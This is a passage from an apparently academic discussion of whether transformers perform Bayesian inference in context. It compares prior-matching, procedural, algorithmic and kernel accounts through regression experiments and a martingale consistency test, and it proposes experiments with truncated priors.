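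The boldest claim, about procedure, is that the network represents a prior and updates it on whatever prompt it receives. Its best-known source is Xie and colleagues (2021), who model training text as a mixture of hidden concepts and explain in-context learning as implicit inference of the concept behind the prompt. Raventós and colleagues summarise this as the model learning a prior over tasks during training and later retrieving the relevant tasks.

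*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) describes a mechanism in small transformers. An early layer sets up a frame of hypotheses, later layers eliminate those that conflict with the data, and the posterior becomes more precise from layer to layer. One attention head in the first layer is uniquely important, while many later heads are partly redundant. When models trained on sequences of length 20 are tested on lengths 30 and 50, their error grows smoothly, with no jump at the training length, which the paper interprets as a sign of a step-by-step algorithm. This is good evidence that the updating continues on longer sequences, but it doesn't show what the network does when no hypothesis in its prior fits.

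These claims are easy to treat as one. For example, *Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?* cites both Xie and Müller for the view that a well-trained transformer performs approximate Bayesian inference in context.

### Which failures count against which claim

Failures outside the training prior cannot refute the claim that transformers match the Bayesian predictor, because that claim covers only prompts drawn from the prior. Refuting it would require a gap between the two on those prompts. A single linear-attention layer has such a gap at ordinary prompt lengths, but deep transformers in the standard configuration mostly do not.

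The procedure claim is much easier to refute. If the network applies one prior and one rule to every prompt, it must give the Bayesian answer on every prompt, including those that training never produced. A wrong answer therefore refutes the claim, provided that Bayes' rule gives a definite answer for that prompt. The table shows which of the failures described in earlier sections meet this condition.

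| Change in the prompt | Bayes predictor for the training prior | Trained transformers | Bearing on the procedure claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer weights, normal prior, no noise | Least squares | Close at three times the length, far off at ten | Against it at large scales |
| Skewed or much smaller inputs | Least squares | Miss it | Against |
| Inputs in directions absent from training | Least squares | Miss it | Against |
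| More examples than in training | Same formula as before | Often get worse, partly because of positional encodings | Against, but partly fixable |
| Weights in directions absent from training | Ignores those directions | Largely ignore them too | Agrees |
| Weights outside a wide cap of the sphere, noisy labels | Stays near the cap | Recover the weights | Against |
| Noisy labels after noise-free training | Undefined | Similar to least squares | None |
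| A line plus a sinusoid | Follows one class or averages both | Erratic curves | Weakly against |

Skewed inputs are the clearest test of Bayesian accounts, because Bayes' rule gives the same formula for every input distribution. Large, normally distributed weights without noise are nearly as clear a test.

One could reply that the network holds the right prior and updates it, but computes too imprecisely on unusual numbers. This may well be true, but anyone who accepts it has given up the procedure claim for the approximation claim, because accuracy then depends on which computations training exercised.

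No row of the table contradicts the approximation claim, but some rows support it only weakly, since the claim allows almost any behaviour where training drew no samples. Results in which the errors follow coverage support it better. Errors on lines grow as more of the test weights lie beyond the longest training draw, and a prior with heavier tails helps with large weights when training uses many functions. But coverage can't explain everything. Garg and colleagues' transformer handles weight vectors of three times the usual length well, even though nearly all of them lie outside the sampled region. The same network fails when the inputs shrink to a third of their usual size. Something in the architecture or the optimisation has to account for the difference.

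### Why failing to match least squares proves little

Two of the most critical papers in this literature train transformers on a restricted prior and then compare them with least squares. Hill and colleagues restricted the training weights in one experiment and the inputs in another. With restricted weights, their transformers failed where a Bayes predictor with the same prior also fails, so only the experiment with restricted inputs counts against Bayesian inference. Hill and colleagues present the two sets of results as equivalent, which is correct if they are used as evidence about least squares.

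*Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* separates two standards. A model meets the weaker one if it predicts accurately on functions and inputs from the training distribution. To meet the stronger one, it must come within a fixed tolerance for every function in the class, at every query in the domain, given any examples that determine the function. Least squares meets the stronger standard for linear functions, at least in exact arithmetic. (On a computer, rounding errors would eventually exceed any fixed tolerance as the numbers grew.)

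A Bayes predictor that uses Naim, Bolte and Asher's uniform prior and assumes a little noise fails the stronger standard by construction. Their models' failure is therefore evidence against the view they were challenging, that transformers run a general learning algorithm, but not against a Bayesian account. The better evidence against a Bayesian account in the same paper is that the models extrapolated somewhat further than any line allowed by the prior could.

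### When matching least squares is the problem

Success outside the training prior can be evidence against a Bayesian account. Transformers trained on weights from a wide cap of the sphere, or from two separate subspaces, do better on the excluded weights than Bayes' rule with the training prior, because that prior is wrong for the test and they don't follow it closely.

There is a way to rescue the Bayesian reading. Suppose the network's effective prior gives a tiny probability ε to functions that training excluded. Then enough evidence will move the posterior to them. This version makes a prediction of its own about prompt length. Let slopes be uniform between −1 and 1, except that with probability ε the slope is uniform between −10 and 10. Let the noise variance be 0.25, the mean squared input 1 and the true slope 2. Each example then adds on average

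$$\frac{(2-1)^2}{2\times 0.25}=2$$

to the logarithm of the odds for slope 2 over slope 1. The excluded slope starts with a handicap of log(1/ε), which is 13.8 when ε is one in a million. After about seven examples the handicap is gone, and the estimate moves from just below 1 to about 2. A network with this kind of prior should collapse toward the prior on short prompts and extrapolate on long ones, with a fairly sudden change in between. A general regression algorithm would show no such change. Average errors over all prompt lengths would hide it, so one would have to plot the predictions example by example.

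### A finite list of tasks

Raventós and colleagues reported the best-known case of a transformer that does better on new tasks by departing from its training prior. They trained transformers on a fixed list of weight vectors in 8 dimensions, with up to 16 noisy examples per prompt, and tested them on new vectors from the normal distribution that had produced the list. With up to about 64 vectors in the list, the transformers matched the Bayes predictor for the list and did badly on new vectors. With longer lists, they moved toward ridge regression and did much better on new vectors than the Bayes predictor for the list.

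More training brought the networks closer to the finite-list predictor only when the list was shorter than a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 vectors. On longer lists, more training brought them closer to ridge regression, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they simply hadn't trained long enough to learn the list. With a list at the threshold, each vector appeared roughly 4,000 to 8,000 times in the basic run of 128 million prompts, so the network had many chances to learn it. In a smaller network with a lower threshold, training four times as long didn't move the threshold.

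To test whether the network is Bayesian but encodes the list imprecisely, Raventós and colleagues replaced each listed vector with a small normal distribution around it, choosing the width that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better than this blurred version. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold but reduced accuracy somewhat, and they suggest that an implicit preference for simpler solutions helps networks generalize beyond the list.

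The paper's title calls the result "non-Bayesian", which is right if the prior is the list of training tasks. If the prior is instead the normal distribution those tasks were drawn from, the same predictions are almost perfectly Bayesian. The experiment thus refutes the matching claim for the first prior and confirms it for the second. It also refutes the literal form of the approximation claim, because the network moves away from the Bayes predictor for its training tasks as it sees more of them. The results still support the weaker claim that the network approximates Bayesian inference under a prior smoother than its data.

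This weaker statement needs a constraint, and the obvious one is that a single prior has to explain all the predictions together. Without it, someone who picks the prior after seeing the predictions can call a wide range of behaviour Bayesian, because ridge regression with any positive definite penalty matrix is the Bayes predictor for some normal prior.

### Checking for consistency without a known prior

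*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) turns this constraint into a test that needs no knowledge of the prior. The test applies to exchangeable data, whose order carries no information. A model that is Bayesian about such data must satisfy the martingale property, which means that its forecast does not change on average when observations sampled from its own predictions are added to its data, because those samples contain no new information.

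A coin makes the property concrete. With a uniform prior on the probability of heads, a Bayesian who has seen three heads and one tail gives the next toss a 2/3 chance of heads. If we add an invented toss, the forecast becomes 5/7 after heads and 4/7 after tails, and the average is

$$\frac23\cdot\frac57+\frac13\cdot\frac47=\frac23$$

A forecaster that squares the counts of heads and tails before turning them into proportions gives heads a probability of 0.9 after three heads and one tail. If the next toss is sampled from that forecast, the updated forecast averages 0.916. Bayesian inference about exchangeable tosses would keep the average at 0.9, so this rule isn't Bayesian inference about such tosses under any prior.

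Falck and colleagues applied the test to Llama-2, Mistral and several GPT models, using coin tosses, normally distributed numbers and synthetic patient records. With 50 observed tosses and 25 generated by the model, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian reference model, although GPT-4 often did not. Violations became more common with 100 generated tosses. On the normally distributed numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the property in the main test. In Llama-2 and GPT-3.5, uncertainty also shrank more slowly with added data than in the reference model. Falck and colleagues conclude that their results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning in language models is Bayesian.

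The conclusion is a little too strong. The test rules out only Bayesian inference that assumes order doesn't matter, and a model trained on text may have learned that order usually does. Small errors also accumulate as the model generates a sequence of data. A model that makes an error on 1 percent of steps has a 63 percent chance of making at least one in 100 steps. Falck and colleagues acknowledge this second problem, so they keep most sequences short and remove outliers.

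None of these models was an in-context regressor, but the test is easy to apply to one. For a normal prior with normal noise, the Bayes predictor is linear in the labels, so only the average invented label matters. One can therefore append a new input labelled with the model's own prediction, and no other prediction should change. Suppose a model runs least squares but caps its outputs at 10. Given the points (1, 3) and (2, 6), it predicts 9 at x = 3 and 10 at x = 4. Appending (4, 10) lowers the fitted slope from 3 to 2.62 and the prediction at x = 3 to 7.9. The check would reveal the output cap on a prompt that never appeared in training, without requiring the noise level or the correct answer. For a uniform prior the Bayes predictor isn't linear, so one would have to average over many invented labels drawn from the model's full predictive distribution.

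### Rival interpretations

Akyürek and colleagues (2022) and von Oswald and colleagues (2023) are usually cited for the view that transformers run a general regression algorithm. Both give explicit parameter settings with which a transformer performs gradient descent on the examples in its prompt. According to Hill and colleagues, von Oswald's group also found that training transformers without feed-forward blocks produces parameters similar to the constructed ones. Raventós and colleagues reply that more experiments are needed to show that trained transformers match such constructions.

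This view explains several results that a narrow prior doesn't, including the extrapolation beyond wide caps and the orderly fits to functions from a class not seen in training. It doesn't easily explain the failures on small inputs, which standard regression algorithms handle without difficulty. Another result from Raventós and colleagues counts against a single fixed algorithm. They repeated their experiment with weights from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a normal distribution. With enough training tasks, the transformer again learned the best predictor for the distribution the tasks were drawn from. That predictor differs from ridge regression because it shrinks small weights proportionally more than large ones. The transformer had therefore learned the shape of the prior from a finite sample of tasks.

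Han and colleagues (2025) and Shen and colleagues (2026) relate in-context learning to kernel methods, which predict from the similarity between the query and each example. The simplest of these is a weighted average of the labels,

$$\hat y=\frac{\sum_i K(x_{\mathrm{query}},x_i)\,y_i}{\sum_i K(x_{\mathrm{query}},x_i)}$$

where K measures similarity. A softmax attention head computes just such an average if it passes on the labels and K is the exponential of the match score, so the comparison is a natural one. As a description of a whole trained network it does poorly. Naim, Bolte and Asher found that on ordinary lines this kind of average had an error about 2,500 times as large as the transformer's, while on lines with a tenfold range of weights its error was only about a tenth of the transformer's. The transformer is much more accurate than the average on familiar prompts and much more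 fragile on unfamiliar ones. Their comparison covers only standard kernels, and a network could learn a similarity measure of its own.

The view that the network is an approximation tied to its training coverage doesn't depend on Bayes' rule, because any flexible function fitted to a limited set of prompts may behave oddly elsewhere. Azizian and Hasan combine this view with the Bayesian one by splitting the error into two parts. Task selection error arises when the examples and the prior fail to identify the right function, and even a perfect Bayes predictor has it. Generalisation error arises because the network learned from finite data. With large weights, a normal prior and enough noiseless examples, task selection error is zero, so the whole failure is generalisation error. With a bounded prior, either could be responsible.

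These interpretations overlap more than the disputes suggest. Kernel ridge regression is the Bayes predictor for a prior over functions called a Gaussian process, and with a linear kernel it is ordinary ridge regression. A transformer that matches ridge regression on standard prompts therefore fits the Bayesian, algorithmic and kernel descriptions equally well. *Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?* uses both the Bayes rule to describe the target of training and the algorithmic view to describe how a network learns that target.

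### A test with equal draws and different supports

One would separate these accounts by training on priors that differ in their support but produce nearly the same training data. In an extreme case, one prior is the standard normal in 20 dimensions, and the other is identical except that it excludes every weight vector longer than 10. The chance that 32 million draws from the standard normal include a vector that long is about 1 in 25,000. Given the same random numbers, training runs on the two priors will therefore almost certainly use the same data and produce networks with identical parameters.

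The Bayes predictors for the full and truncated normal priors disagree about longer weight vectors. For a vector of length 13.4, with 40 examples and a noise variance of 0.25, the normalised error is below 0.02 under the full prior and at least 0.58 under the truncated one. One network can't match both predictors, and its behaviour on such vectors can't depend on which prior the experimenter wrote down. The procedure claim is therefore false if "the prior" includes the support that the experimenter intended. The claim can still be true of an effective prior that the network forms from the training draws and its own inductive bias.

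Researchers can look for that effective prior by raising the number of draws from outside the main range in steps. The earlier example, with slopes between −1 and 1 and a wider range with probability ε, suits this test because changing ε affects the number of outside slopes in training much more than it affects the Bayes predictor. If ε falls from one in a thousand to one in a billion, the Bayes predictor needs only about seven more examples for its estimate to move to a slope of 2. The same change cuts the expected number of outside slopes in 32 million training draws from about 29,000 to 0.03. The table shows the slope that each account implies when the true slope is 2.

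| Account | ε = 0 | ε = one in a billion | ε = one in a thousand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule with the stated prior | Just below 1 | Near 2 after about 10 examples | Near 2 after about 4 examples |
| General regression algorithm | Near 2 | Near 2 | Near 2 |
| Approximation tied to coverage | Not fixed in advance | Same as for ε = 0 | Near 2 |

The most informative settings lie between the last two columns, where training includes between a few dozen and a few thousand outside draws. A network that had formed a prior and updated it would switch from collapse to extrapolation at some prompt length, and that length would shrink logarithmically as ε increased. If accuracy depends on coverage instead, a few dozen draws would hardly help at any prompt length, and accuracy would improve as the number of draws grew.

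A sphere would be better than a line. All weight vectors of length 1 produce labels of the same typical size, so an output ceiling couldn't be mistaken for a prior. Goddard and colleagues have already measured the case ε = 0 on the sphere. Their models trained on narrow caps failed outside the cap, contrary to the general algorithm, while those trained on wide caps succeeded there, contrary to Bayes' rule with the stated prior. The models in each comparison should start from the same parameters and see the training prompts in the same order. The whole set should be repeated with several seeds, because earlier models that differed only in their seed behaved differently on unfamiliar prompts.

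Raventós and colleagues have come closest to this design. A long finite list and the full normal distribution have entirely different supports, yet transformers trained on them had similar learning curves and final accuracy. Their parameters also lay in the same basin of the loss, whereas high barriers separated the networks trained on short lists from those trained on unlimited tasks. However, the new test vectors came from the same normal distribution as the list, so the experiment shows how networks behave between training tasks but not beyond the outermost ones.
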